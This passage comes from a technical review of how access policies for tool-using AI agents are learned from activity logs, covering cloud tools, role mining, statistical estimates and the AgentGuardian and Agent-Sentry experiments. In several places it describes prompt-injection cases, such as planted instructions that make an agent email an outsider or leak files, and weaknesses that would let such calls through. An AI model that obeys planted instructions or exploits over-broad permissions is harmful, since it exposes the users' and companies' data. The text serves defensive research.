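If the requests were spread evenly, half the log covers about six weeks, and the policies would have run for another six weeks without a false denial. This is better evidence that learned permissions can last than anything in the network studies, but it comes from a small number of roles in development accounts and doesn't count the permissions that fell out of use during the later weeks. The early failures involved roles whose logs began with requests that created resources or wrote data. Those roles later deleted the resources or moved the data elsewhere. A short log from the start of a project can therefore cover the system's setup and miss much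 of what it does afterwards.

### Permitting whatever happened while recording

Operating systems have offered similar tools for years. SELinux, a part of Linux, restricts what each program may do to each type of file. An administrator can run it in permissive mode, and the `audit2allow` command then turns the logged violations into rules that allow them. AppArmor, an alternative to SELinux, has a comparable learning mode.

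`audit2allow` cannot distinguish legitimate actions from illegitimate ones. If an intruder was using the program during the recording, the new rules will permit what the intruder did. Ordinary mistakes can also lead to unsafe rules. Suppose an administrator moves a web page from a home directory to the web server's folder. The file keeps its old label, which marks it as a user's own file, so SELinux logs a violation when the web server reads it. The administrator should relabel the file, but a rule from `audit2allow` could instead let the web server read every file with that label, including private ones. An administrator therefore has to review each proposed rule and ask why the action happened.

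Cloud algorithms have the same weakness. The one in the 16-month study keeps adding rules until they cover every log entry, and the tool by D'Antoni and colleagues guarantees that the new policy allows every logged request. They assume that the log contains no malicious requests because companies often run applications in a trial mode before opening them to users. This assumption is less safe for agents, which may encounter planted instructions even during a trial.

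### IAM Access Analyzer

AWS offers policy learning through a service called IAM (Identity and Access Management) Access Analyzer. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) describes how administrators can use it to see when each policy was last used and remove long-unused ones. They can also use it to generate a policy from a user's recent activity, though the result may be too strict and need loosening by hand. The last-used dates help identify stale grants, which the network products' routine updates cannot find.

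The service also reports unused actions, but in 2024 these reports did not contain complete requests. They could show that a role never deleted anything, for example, but not that it read only one folder. When D'Antoni and colleagues tried to turn 180 days of these reports into rules for six roles, their first attempt produced a rule that denied every action for every role. The algorithm searched for a common pattern in the names of the unused actions. Because the names came from different services, the only pattern that matched them all was a wildcard. A version that used lists of exact names reduced the permitted actions by 57% on average.

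*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) criticises log-based methods for missing code that did not run while the logs were recorded, and notes that Access Analyzer can only report excess permissions after deployment. The tool it presents examines source code instead. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) also derives policies from application code without running it. Analysing source code suits conventional software, where the code determines which operations can happen, but it would help less with an agent, whose model picks the tools during the run.

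For agents, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends using Access Analyzer to generate policies from CloudTrail logs, then reviewing them every quarter to remove permissions that the agents no longer need. It also advises capping each role's permissions and issuing temporary credentials for each task. It warns against expanding an agent's permissions after an access error without checking whether the request was legitimate, a practice that causes unrevoked permissions to accumulate.

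An agent's needs may change at any time, so an agent that stops needing a permission the day after a quarterly review keeps it for about three months. CloudTrail covers only activity within AWS, so it won't contain calls to tools that run entirely elsewhere. Even within AWS, the log may not distinguish one agent from another. AWS's own tool gateway runs under a single role, which needs every permission that any of its tools requires. A policy learned from that role's activity would cover the combined needs of invoice, support and coding agents, and the company would have to use other controls to separate each agent's access.

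### Tools that record agents and then enforce

Some newer products apply record-then-enforce directly to agents. The material on these products comes from their makers, so it is evidence of what they offer but not of how well they work. Researchers have also built experimental systems on the same idea, including AgentGuardian and Agent-Sentry.

AgentPerms is an early open-source tool that places a proxy between the agent's host application and its MCP servers. During recording, the proxy logs every tool call and passes it on. AgentPerms then writes a policy file that lists the tools the agent used and the smallest set of folders that covers the files it touched. It also adds rules that either deny dangerous operations, such as deleting a code repository, or refer them to a human. Once enforcement begins, the proxy blocks calls to any tool outside the list. The approval rules override the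 list of allowed tools, so a dangerous tool can still require approval even if the agent used it during recording, which offers some protection against the problem with `audit2allow`.

AgentPerms also stores each tool's name, description and input format, and can warn when one of them changes. It has no similar check for a new model, a rewritten prompt or a different kind of work. Its documentation describes no automatic relearning, so somebody has to decide to record again.

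According to the documentation, the example policy blocked all eight sample attacks, including the theft of a private key and the deletion of a database table. A call counts as blocked if the policy denies it or sends it to a human. A policy that denied every call would get the same score, so the test cannot show whether an agent could still do its job.

ARMO, a cloud security company, sells a more elaborate system. *Runtime-Derived Least Privilege for AI Agents* (Ben Naim, 2026), by ARMO's vice president of product management, describes how the system records activity at three levels: network connections and cloud identities, the requests a program makes to its operating system, and tool calls with their parameters. The system then turns the record into policies at each level. Ben Naim considers the tool calls the most informative for most agents, because a permitted connection can still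 carry a request for data the agent has no reason to retrieve.

Like D'Antoni and colleagues, Ben Naim favours rules that allow some variation. If an agent read files from one research folder, the policy might let it read from any folder with the same prefix, but not write to them. A policy that permits only the exact calls in the log fails as soon as somebody renames the folder or a prompt leads the agent to make slightly different calls.

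How long to observe an agent depends on how varied its work is. Ben Naim expects an agent with a fixed prompt and few tools to settle within seven days, while one that writes code may not settle within thirty. Ben Naim suggests stopping the recording when new kinds of behaviour appear less than once a day. For a stable agent that ran for two weeks, Ben Naim would permit only behaviour seen more than five times across more than three sessions, and have a person review the rest.

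These thresholds filter out many one-off accidents, but they work badly for rare legitimate tasks. An invoice agent might show no new behaviour for two weeks in April, so recording would stop long before the quarter-end. Even if recording included the quarter-end, a single call to `close_quarter` would fall below the threshold, and the reviewer would have to decide whether to allow it. Repeated attacks could also pass as normal behaviour if the planted instructions reach enough sessions. Ben Naim accepts that no threshold can show that a single odd event was the start of an attack, and recommends continuing to watch for such events after enforcement begins.

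ARMO's approach treats a learned policy as something that expires. Four changes should trigger relearning:

- a new version of the model
- a change to the prompt template
- a new or altered tool
- a change in the agent's identity permissions

The list omits changes in what users ask for. If a company stops offering refunds, for example, its support agents' `issue_refund` permission becomes a stale grant without setting off any of the four triggers.

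Ben Naim says overly literal policies can break agents within days, but gives no failure rates. AWS's guidance and the AgentPerms documentation don't report false denials from live use either. The cloud studies count false denials, but only by replaying old logs, which cannot show how a live agent would respond to a refusal.

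## Theory: when permissions learned from a log remain valid

The cloud studies counted false denials by checking a learned policy against later activity. An engineer who has data only from the observation window can estimate them with a formula from the 1950s that needs little more than a count of the calls that occurred exactly once. The formula assumes that calls are independent and that behaviour does not change, and both assumptions fit agents less well than servers.

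### Machines and agents compared

| | Server | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a group | Machines with similar connections | Agents with similar tool calls |
| Reach of a rule | Source, destination and port | Tool, and sometimes its arguments |
| Source of behaviour | Installed programs and their settings | Model, prompt, tool descriptions, stored memory, the user's request, and the text that tools return |
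| Typical changes | New software, or a service that moves | A change in any of the above, including new kinds of request |

A server usually has one job, so a month of its connections is a record of that job. An agent that takes requests from anyone may do five jobs in a day, all recorded in the same log. Permissions learned from that log cover all five jobs on every run.

The code on a server also limits what the server will do. An administrator can write an SELinux policy for a known program, but a language model "represents all possible programs at once", according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). The paper adds that an agent has no developer to set its access policy, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. This is truer of a general assistant than of an invoice agent, whose operator chooses the prompt and the tools. Even so,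 the invoice agent's next call depends partly on what the last tool returned. Surapani and colleagues contrast this with older software agents, which worked from a fixed set of actions in an environment their programmers had modelled.

A change to a server usually shows up in an inventory, for example as a new software version, but a change to an agent may not. *EATS* (2026) gave a medical agent stored experience of how reliable its tools were on different cases. Before, the agent followed its visual question-answering tool with a classifier 29% of the time, as a routine check. With the stored experience, it did so 16% of the time and more often asked the first tool another question. An agent that builds up such memory in ordinary use can change its behaviour when nobody has edited anything, and none of the four relearning triggers that Ben Naim lists would detect this.

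### Rules on tools and rules on arguments

A tool name often covers both routine and harmful actions. A support agent can use `send_reply` to tell a customer that a parcel is late, or to send another customer's address to a stranger. A coding agent can use `read_file` to open a style guide or a private key. The two uses of each tool look the same in a log of tool names, so a rule learned from that log has to permit both or neither.

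Surapani and colleagues criticise systems that only shorten the list of tools and leave each remaining tool with broad powers. They hold that least privilege for agents applies at five levels:

- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool
- which arguments the agent may pass, such as the recipient, file path or amount
- how much data the tool returns to the model
- how much authority a sub-agent inherits

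A learned list of tools covers only the first level. If the log includes arguments, an engineer can also learn rules for the third.

Even precise rules on single calls miss some harmful combinations. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be fine, but an agent that does the first and then the second can leak the file. The same problem arises between agents. Parisel (2026) points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve another agent's access. Reviewing permissions one at a time would miss such paths, so Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which others, through shared files or direct messages, and repeating the analysis whenever permissions or resources change.

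Rules that list exact arguments would block nearly every new call, because every invoice has its own number. A workable compromise is to define a permission as a tool paired with a broad resource, such as `read_file` on the contracts folder. This is similar to the folder rules of D'Antoni and colleagues.

### Role mining

An engineer can write the log as a matrix, with one row for each agent and one column for each permission. A 1 means that the agent used the permission, and a 0 means that it did not. Suppose four agents in an accounts department produced this matrix:

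| Agent | Read invoices | Look up suppliers | Post entries | Schedule payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Invoice B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Payments | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Month-end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Role mining looks for a small set of roles that explains such a matrix. *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise*, by Vaidya, Atluri and colleagues, restates the version that Vaidya's group formalised in 2007. The task is to split the matrix into two smaller ones, one showing which agents hold which roles and the other showing which permissions each role contains. An agent has a permission if at least one of its roles contains it. The basic problem is to find the fewest roles that reproduce the original matrix exactly. It is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, and practical tools use approximate methods.

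Two roles are enough here. A bookkeeping role contains the first three permissions, and a payments role contains the permissions to look up suppliers and schedule payments. The month-end agent holds both roles. The roles grant the agents 12 permissions in total, exactly as many as the agents used.

Security groups of the kind that k-means produces are less flexible, because each agent belongs to only one. An exact fit now takes three groups, since the month-end agent matches nobody else. If the company wants only two groups, it has to merge that agent with others, and each group then gets every permission that any member used. The number of excess grants is:

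Excess grants = (agents in the group × permissions on the shared list) − permissions the agents used

If the month-end agent joins the two invoice agents, all three get all four permissions. They used 10 of those 12 grants, so the merger creates 3 × 4 − 10 = 2 excess grants, which let both invoice agents schedule payments. If the month-end agent joins the payments agent instead, the merger creates 2 × 4 − 6 = 2 excess grants, which let the payments agent read invoices and post entries. The two mergers create the same number of excess grants but different risks. The first gives payment rights to two agents that read documents from outsiders. The second lets the payments agent both post an entry and pay it, which many companies prevent. Putting all four agents in one group creates 4 × 4 − 12 = 4 excess grants.

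Real records contain mistakes, so Vaidya and colleagues also describe two versions that tolerate some mismatch. One looks for the fewest roles that keep mismatches within a set limit, and the other looks for the fewest mismatches possible with a fixed number of roles. Both count a mismatch on payments the same as one on looking up suppliers.

Vaidya and colleagues show what happens when roles exactly reproduce a permission matrix that contains mistakes. Their example has four users and five permissions, and two roles describe the correct matrix. They then add three permissions that the users should not have and remove one that a user needs. The smallest set of roles that exactly reproduces the changed matrix has three roles. One of them contains a permission that was only in the matrix by mistake, and anyone who is later given that role also gets that permission. For an agent, the mistaken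 entry could be a call that an attacker planted during recording.

The method that Vaidya and colleagues test can discard 1s that it cannot explain but never turns a 0 into a 1. This suits their data, which are lists of permissions that administrators granted. Such lists tend to contain too much because people forget to revoke permissions. A log of calls also contains too little, because it omits every permission that the agents will need but have not used yet. Role mining of this kind cannot add those permissions to the matrix, although an agent may still gain some of them if its group includes permissions that it has not used.

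Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) further object in *PRISM* that an agent may call a tool often without needing it. They prefer to remove tools and check whether the task still succeeds, but acknowledge that their method also assumes a stable mix of tasks.

### Estimating false denials from rare calls

A log can omit most of the tools in a large library. *SkillGraph* (2026) analysed 49,831 successful agent runs and found that they used 4,988 of about 16,000 available tools. A permission list learned from those runs would withhold more than two thirds of the library. How much this matters depends on the probability that the next call needs a tool outside the list, which statisticians call the missing mass.

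The standard estimate of the missing mass is the Good-Turing estimate:

Estimated false-denial rate = permissions seen exactly once / total calls in the log

*Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) traces the method to the code-breaking work of Good and Turing during the Second World War. One way to understand the method is to remove one call from the log and learn the list from the rest. The list will refuse the removed call only if that call's permission occurred just once in the full log. Repeating this for every call gives the share of calls that the list would have refused.

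The algebra leads to the same result. Assume that calls are independent and that each permission keeps the same probability p throughout:

1. The probability that n calls all miss a given permission is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The probability that the next call uses that permission and meets a refusal is therefore p(1 − p)ⁿ. The sum over all permissions is the expected rate of refusals.
3. In a log of n + 1 calls, the probability that the permission appears exactly once is (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ. The sum over all permissions is the expected number that appear once.
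4. The sum in step 3 is n + 1 times the sum in step 2. Dividing the number of permissions seen once by the number of calls therefore estimates the rate of refusals, and in a long log the difference between n and n + 1 is negligible.

In an invented example, a fleet of agents shares one list. The log holds 10,000 calls, and 12 tool-and-resource pairs occur exactly once, so the estimated rate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. If the fleet makes 2,000 calls a day, the gateway will refuse about 2.4 of them. An attacker may have induced some of those calls, and refusing them would be correct, so 2.4 is closer to an upper estimate of daily false denials than to an exact one.

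The count of 12 could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance, which would change the estimate to 1.6 or 3.2 refusals a day. The error can be larger in logs of mostly rare calls. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. For 10,000 calls, that is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, or 16 refusals a day.

The same calculation puts a price on several choices from earlier in the process:

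- **More precise rules.** If the company lists exact arguments and 4,000 of the 10,000 calls have arguments that occur once, the estimated rate is 40%, or 800 refusals a day.
- **Separate lists.** Suppose two agents each used the same permission once. On separate lists, each of them adds one to the count of permissions seen once. On a shared list the permission has occurred twice, so it adds nothing. Merging agents therefore reduces false denials while it creates excess grants.
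- **Minimum counts.** Ben Naim would automatically permit only behaviour that occurred more than five times. Removing one call at a time shows the cost, because the list then refuses every call whose permission occurs six times or fewer in the full log. If 120 of the fleet's calls are of this kind, the rate is 1.2%, or 24 refusals a day, until somebody reviews the rest.

A low rate does not mean that the list is nearly complete. Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, borrow two measures from ecologists, who use them to judge how well a survey has sampled the species in an area. Coverage is the share of future events that belong to a known kind, and completeness is the share of all kinds that the log contains. To estimate completeness, they first estimate the number of kinds still missing:

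Missing kinds ≥ (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)

Suppose the fleet used 150 different pairs, of which 12 occurred once and 8 occurred twice. At least 144/16 = 9 pairs are missing. Coverage is about 99.9%, but completeness is at most 94%, and an agent could need one of the missing pairs to close the books.

### Why calls within a run are not independent

The derivation assumes that each call is drawn independently, but an agent's calls depend on earlier ones. *AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2025) measured this dependence across 322 runs and 6,014 calls in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. Without knowledge of earlier calls, the entropy of the next tool was 3.50 bits, about the same as a choice between 11 equally likely tools. It fell to 2.52 bits given the previous call and to 1.93 bits given the previous two, which is about the same as a choice between four.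 After `go_to`, the agent called `look_around` 88.7% of the time.

Repeated calls within a single run can make the Good-Turing estimate too low. Suppose one unusual request leads an agent to check a shipment's status three times in one run. The permission appears three times in the log, so the formula doesn't count it among the permissions seen only once, even though only one task has needed it.

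*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows how large the error can be. In its example, a process usually repeats its last item and occasionally jumps to a random item from a very large set. The log then contains few different items, so most of the set remains unseen. Since nearly every item in the log appears several times in a row, few appear only once. The true probability that a fresh draw is an unseen item averages at least 75%, while the estimate averages 25% or less. A longer log does not help as long as the set of possible items is much larger than the log.

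Their solution is to remove neighbouring observations along with the one under test, so that an item cannot count as familiar just because it occurred a moment earlier. For agents, the natural block to remove is a whole run. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, provide a formula that does this. They treat each observation as a set of features, which for an agent would be the permissions that one run used:

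Expected new permissions in the next run = permissions seen in exactly one run / number of runs

Suppose the fleet's 10,000 calls came from 2,000 runs of five calls each, and 30 permissions appeared in only one run. These include the 12 that occurred once, while the other 18 occurred several times in the same run. The formula predicts 30/2,000 = 0.015 new permissions per run. At 400 runs a day, that is six new permissions a day, each causing at least one refusal. The estimate from single calls was 2.4 a day. It also follows that at most 1.5% of runs should have a call refused, which may be more useful to an operator than the share of calls refused.

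Both estimates rely on calls recorded while nothing blocked them. Once the gateway starts refusing calls, the agents' retries and workarounds will change the counts.

### Why a 30-day window misses quarterly work

Counting by run still assumes that the runs are a fair sample of future work. April's runs represent ordinary days but include no quarter-end work. A 30-day window with a random start date has only about a one-in-three chance of including the last day of a quarter, because a quarter has about 91 days. An engineer needs about three months of logs to be sure of including one quarter-end, and about six months to see whether the work is the same at the next one.

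Operators can't detect this gap from the count of rare calls. The formula includes only permissions with a count of one, and `close_quarter` has a count of zero if no run in April closed the books. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 calls on the last day of the quarter need permissions that the agents use on no other day. The gateway refuses those 200 calls, which are 10% of that day's calls but only 0.11% of the quarter's, so the average refusal rate rises from 0.12% to about 0.23%. An operator who watches only the average could overlook the failure.

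Imenkamp and colleagues class seasonal work as recurring drift, alongside sudden changes, gradual changes, and small changes that add up. They argue against a window of fixed length, and their method extends the window until further events add little coverage. Like Ben Naim's rule for when to stop recording, the method would stop well before the end of the quarter if ordinary April work soon became repetitive. They also warn that a small sample may contain no item that occurs only once, and the formula then gives full coverage. For example, an agent that has made each of three calls twice would have an estimated false-denial rate of zero.

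The 30-day window that scored best in Sanders and Yue's study does not contradict this, because their score gave rare tasks little weight. A practical way to cover rare tasks is to get a calendar of them from the people responsible and add the permissions by hand, or to run the tasks in a test environment during recording.

### Adding drift

If the fleet's behaviour changes after the company has fixed its list, the total variation distance measures how far the new distribution of calls is from the old one. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of calls. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes in each permission's share of calls. If lookups fall from 30% to 25% of calls, posted entries rise from 10% to 15%, and the other shares stay the same, the distance is (0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.05.

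The distance limits how much the false-denial rate can rise. Let U be the set of calls that the list refuses. The list stays the same, so U does too. The old rate is the probability of U under the old distribution, and the new rate is its probability under the new one. The two probabilities cannot differ by more than the total variation distance, because that distance is the largest difference for any set of calls. Therefore:

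New false-denial rate ≤ old false-denial rate + total variation distance

For the fleet, a distance of 0.05 allows a refusal rate of up to 0.12% + 5% = 5.12%, or about 102 refusals a day instead of 2.4. Recording ten times as many calls might cut the 0.12% to almost nothing, but the limit would still be about 5%, so even a small drift can outweigh the gain from a longer observation window.

The 5.12% is an upper bound, reached only if all the new behaviour falls outside the list, and the real rate may be far lower. In the example with lookups and entries, the list already permits both, so the rate stays at 0.12%. Similarly, in *EATS*, the distribution of what followed the medical agent's question-answering tool changed by at least 0.13, but the main shift was between two tools the agent already used. A list of tool names would have blocked none of those calls, though rules that also specified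 the order of calls might have blocked some.

The bound is useful only if the company knows the distance, which it cannot measure from a gateway log alone. The log shows refused calls but not what the agent would have done next if the gateway had allowed them. The company could instead replay a fixed set of requests in a sandbox before each update. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) defines behavioural drift as the share of identical requests for which two versions of a system choose different outcomes. Its purpose is to find the requests that need inspection.

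The same number is also an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two versions' outcome distributions, because requests with unchanged outcomes contribute equally to both. Suppose a company defines the outcome as the set of permissions a run uses, replays 500 requests, and finds that 15 outcomes change. The distance for that sample is at most 15/500, or 0.03. At 400 runs a day, the update should cause refusals in at most about 12 additional runs a day, subject to sampling error.

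This limit can be much too high, because the same version of an agent may choose different tools when it handles the same request again. Replaying old requests also cannot detect new kinds of work. If the company starts selling in another country in May, requests from April will not include the resulting tasks. Changes in the system and changes in the requests therefore need separate checks, one that tests the system on a fixed set of requests and one that examines incoming requests.

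### Why the bound does not cover stale grants

The bound concerns calls that the list refuses, and a stale grant produces none. Four possible changes to the fleet show how little the distance and the refusals have to do with stale grants:

| Change | Distance | Refusals per day | New stale grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, 5% of calls, move to an unlisted tool | 0.05 | 102 | 1 |
| Payments, 5% of calls, move to another listed tool | 0.05 | 2.4 | 1 |
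| 5% of calls shift between two listed tools that both stay in use | 0.05 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Agents stop deleting suppliers, 0.01% of calls, and use another listed tool | 0.0001 | 2.4 | 1 |

The last change produces little measured drift, but the permission it leaves behind may be the most dangerous one on the list. Total variation distance weights a permission by how often agents use it, not by the damage it could do. It also takes the learned list as its starting point, so it does not measure the excess permissions granted by merging agents.

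A grant can become out of date within a single task, too quickly for a monthly list to reflect the change. Surapani and colleagues observe that a call may be justified as the first step of a task but not as the fiftieth, after the user has changed the instructions or the work is complete.

A company can look for stale grants by checking how long each permission has gone unused, but rare permissions take a long time to test. Under the same assumption of independence, a permission that used to account for one call in 1,000 has almost no chance of being absent from 10,000 calls, so if it is absent, its use has almost certainly declined. A permission that accounted for one call in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the same log even if nothing has changed. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 calls, or 15 days for this fleet. The test fails for scheduled work, since `close_quarter`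 would go unused for those 15 days even if it were still needed.

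## Experiments that learn an agent's limits from its past runs

The formulas above rest on assumptions about future behaviour, but an experiment can test a learned policy directly on unseen runs. Two systems from 2026, AgentGuardian and Agent-Sentry, record an agent's runs, learn limits from the record and check new tool calls against those limits. Beyond a list of tools, AgentGuardian learns the order of tool calls and what their arguments look like, while Agent-Sentry learns where the arguments come from. Neither system puts agents into security groups, so the experiments test whether a log can supply usable limits, but not whether agents can share them.

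### How AgentGuardian turns logs into a policy

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) starts with a staging period in which users give the agent only valid requests. Monitoring software records the prompts, the model's written reasoning and the tool calls. AgentGuardian then generates a separate three-part policy for each tool that each agent uses.

AgentGuardian builds a control flow graph that shows which tool may follow which. The graph has an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one staging run. In the paper's example, an agent called Senior Data Researcher lists the files in a folder, reads one or more of them, and then searches the internet. If planted text led the agent to search before reading any files, the graph would contain no path for that call.

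**Argument patterns.** AgentGuardian looks for patterns in the recorded arguments instead of listing each one exactly. It converts each call into a list of 150 numbers, so that similar calls have similar lists. Of these numbers, 64 represent the tool's input, and most of the others represent the model's reasoning, the result and the type of tool. AgentGuardian then clusters the calls and looks for beginnings and endings that the inputs in each cluster share. It uses these to draft regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then merges the drafts into a smaller set.

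The policy also sets numeric ranges for measurements such as input length, processing time and time of day. The Senior Data Researcher may read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, with at most 9,318 tokens (word fragments) going into the model and 124 coming out.

AgentGuardian checks each call against all three parts. If a call fails this check, the software raises an alert and reports the violation to the model, and in critical cases it can stop the agent.

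The numeric ranges make the policy sensitive to changes unrelated to permissions. A new model that writes longer answers could exceed the limit of 124 tokens while reading the same files. The policy will also block an invoice agent that closes the books at 21:00 if nobody worked late during staging.

Abaev and colleagues keep policies separate even when two agents use the same tool. Their knowledge assistant reads office documents and their IT support agent reads system configuration files, so a shared policy would let each agent read the other's files. The accounts department example showed the same problem with merging.

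### A file pattern that allows too much

The printed policy for the Senior Data Researcher's file-reading tool contains this regular expression:

`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

According to its caption, the expression limits the agent to text files in the Cars and AI folders, and within the AI folder to names that start with "ai" and end with "-2025". The vertical bars separate three alternatives, and a path has to match only one of them. Since `[^\s]*` stands for any string without spaces, the alternatives are:

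- any path under `Cars/`
- any path under `AI/` that continues with `ai-` and ends with `-2025`
- any path without spaces

The last alternative makes the other two redundant. A slash is not a space, so the expression accepts `./AI/salaries.txt` and `./HR/dismissals.txt`. It even accepts `./../../passwords.txt`, which leads out of the agent's working folder unless some other check stops it. The expression may include this alternative because the agent read a file in the top folder during staging. In that case `[^\s/]*`, which excludes slashes, would have been enough.

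The printed example shows that a policy can look precise and still let an agent read nearly every text file it can reach, although one example can't show how often this happens. A reviewer who relied on the caption would approve the policy. Testing each expression on a few forbidden paths would catch this kind of mistake, which can't be found using the staging log because the log holds only paths that the policy should accept.

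### AgentGuardian's results

Abaev and colleagues tested two applications. The Knowledge Assistant researches a topic and emails a summary, and IT Support diagnoses computer problems. For each application they generated 100 normal requests, used 60 for staging and kept 40 for testing. They added 10 misleading requests to each test.

| | Knowledge Assistant | IT Support |
|---|---|---|
| Normal requests tested | 40 | 40 |
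| Wrongly refused | 5 | 3 |
| Failed because of the model's own errors | 4 | 2 |
| Misleading requests tested | 10 | 10 |
| Wrongly accepted | 0 | 2 |

AgentGuardian wrongly refused 8 of 80 normal requests and wrongly accepted 2 of 20 misleading ones, an error rate of 10% in both cases. With only 20 misleading requests, the true rate of wrong acceptance could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%.

The 10% refusal rate excludes six normal requests that AgentGuardian flagged as violations after the model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. Abaev and colleagues count these separately because AgentGuardian was right to flag the mistakes, but the users' valid requests still failed. In total, 14 of the 80 normal requests (17.5%) ended in a violation.

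Four of the eight wrong refusals came from the numeric ranges. These requests had inputs up to five times longer than expected or took up to ten times as long to process, although the test already allowed twice the learned limit. The other four followed a tool order that had not occurred in staging. Sixty runs are too few to reliably include uncommon orders. If one run in 100 uses a particular order, there is a 55% chance that 60 independent runs will miss it. None of the wrong refusals came from the argument patterns, but patterns as broad as the printed one would hardly ever refuse anything.

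The misleading requests were a mild test. The printed examples for the Knowledge Assistant contain the malformed email addresses `gracewilson@@mail` and `isabellahughes.mailc`, which an ordinary web form would reject. The IT Support examples are closer to attacks. In one, the user complains of a slow system and tells the agent to list every user on the company network. In all of these examples the harmful text is in the user's own request, whereas an invoice agent would encounter it in a document or a tool's reply.

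Abaev and colleagues also generated policies from 10 and 30 requests. With 10, the patterns for the file-writing tool accepted any text, and with 60 they became much narrower. A plain list of tools instead grants fewer permissions when the log is short, so an operator who ends staging early would get false denials from a plain list but excess grants from AgentGuardian's patterns. *VEPA* (2026) notes that overly permissive rules were also a concern in earlier work on mining access rules from sparse logs.

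### Changing the model

Abaev and colleagues ran the main test with OpenAI's gpt-4.1, then repeated it with the smaller gpt-4o-mini. The number of normal runs that failed because of the model rose from 4 to 24 for the Knowledge Assistant and from 2 to 13 for IT Support. If each test again had 40 normal requests, gpt-4o-mini's failure rates were 60% and 33%.

AgentGuardian probably learned new policies for the smaller models, in which case this experiment isn't direct evidence on whether permissions stay valid when the model changes. The description of the experiment doesn't specify which policies applied. But according to the paper's conclusion, the smaller models' planning errors entered the collected traces and led to worse policies, which can happen only if AgentGuardian learned new policies from those models' runs.

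The result is still relevant to relearning. If a company switches to a weaker model and learns a new policy from a month of its logs, those logs will include the model's mistakes, and the new policy may permit them. Abaev and colleagues report that detection became less accurate with the smaller model, but they do not give its rates of wrong acceptance or refusal. They also do not report the simpler experiment of freezing the gpt-4.1 policies and running the smaller model under them.

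### How Agent-Sentry uses the source of each argument

A list of permitted values cannot distinguish two calls that use the same value for different reasons. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of Lily, a colleague whom the user asks the agent to email in some tasks. In another task, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, but planted instructions direct the agent to send Lily a message. The list must include her address for the legitimate emails to go through, but then it also permits the attack.

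Agent-Sentry therefore records where the value of every argument came from, called its provenance. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, giving the account number in the request and telling the agent to find the amount in a file. Agent-Sentry stores these sources as a provenance graph, with arrows from the request and the file-reading call to the payment call. It treats the file as untrusted because an outsider may have written its contents.

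It then checks each call that changes something, such as a payment or a deletion, in up to three stages:

1. **Classifier.** XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, estimates the probability that the call is malicious from 17 measurements. These include the share of arguments from untrusted sources and whether a value appears word for word in the user's request. Agent-Sentry allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above.
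2. **Allowlist.** For calls in between, Agent-Sentry looks up values such as recipients and account numbers in a list taken from earlier normal runs. It allows the call if the values are known and come from trusted sources.
3. **Model judge.** A separate language model reads the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted sources, then decides the remaining calls.

Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model to identify where each value came from, and an attacker may have influenced that model. It partly guards against false attributions by checking whether the value appears in the claimed source.

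The classifier needs examples of successful attacks as well as normal runs. A company with only a month of ordinary logs would have to stage attacks on its own agents before it could train one. Sequeira and Iqbal also built an alternative that combines 11 hand-written checks into rules. These rules also need labelled attacks, and the system allows a call if no rule applies. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite, a fail-safe default.

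### Results on similar tasks

Existing test suites had too few normal tasks for a classifier to learn from, so Sequeira and Iqbal generated more. Their Agent-Sentry Bench covers seven agents, including ones for banking, travel and shopping. It contains 5,380 traces, of which 3,299 are normal runs and 2,081 are successful attacks. They split the tasks into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four.

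Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of normal runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks, and it sent 3.1% of its decisions to the model judge. With hand-written checks in place of the classifier, it allowed 89.3% of normal runs and blocked 95.3% of attacks, and the judge decided 31% of the calls.

Sequeira and Iqbal also tried Progent, which checks calls against lists of permitted tools and argument values. They had updated the lists from the benchmark's normal runs. Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of normal runs, and only 9% of the travel agent's normal runs. This suggests that permissions based on exact values can block too much legitimate work, though a hand-tuned policy might have done better.

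The model judge's results weaken the case for learning from logs. Used alone with a carefully written prompt, the judge allowed 98.0% of normal runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks without learning from past runs. However, it was much more fragile, and with a simpler prompt the same model allowed 82.0% of normal runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks. It also added about 2.4 seconds to a run, compared with 0.07 seconds for the full system with the classifier.

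### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

The most relevant test of whether learned limits are valid used a second benchmark, Native-Trace Bench. It holds 670 traces from the original tasks of two test suites, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The agents, tools and simulated data are the same as in Agent-Sentry Bench, but users tend to leave every sensitive detail to a file or message, as in "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill". Users in Agent-Sentry Bench often give the account number themselves.

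Each cell below gives the share of normal runs allowed, followed by the share of attacks blocked:

| Trained on | Tested on | With the classifier | With hand-written checks |
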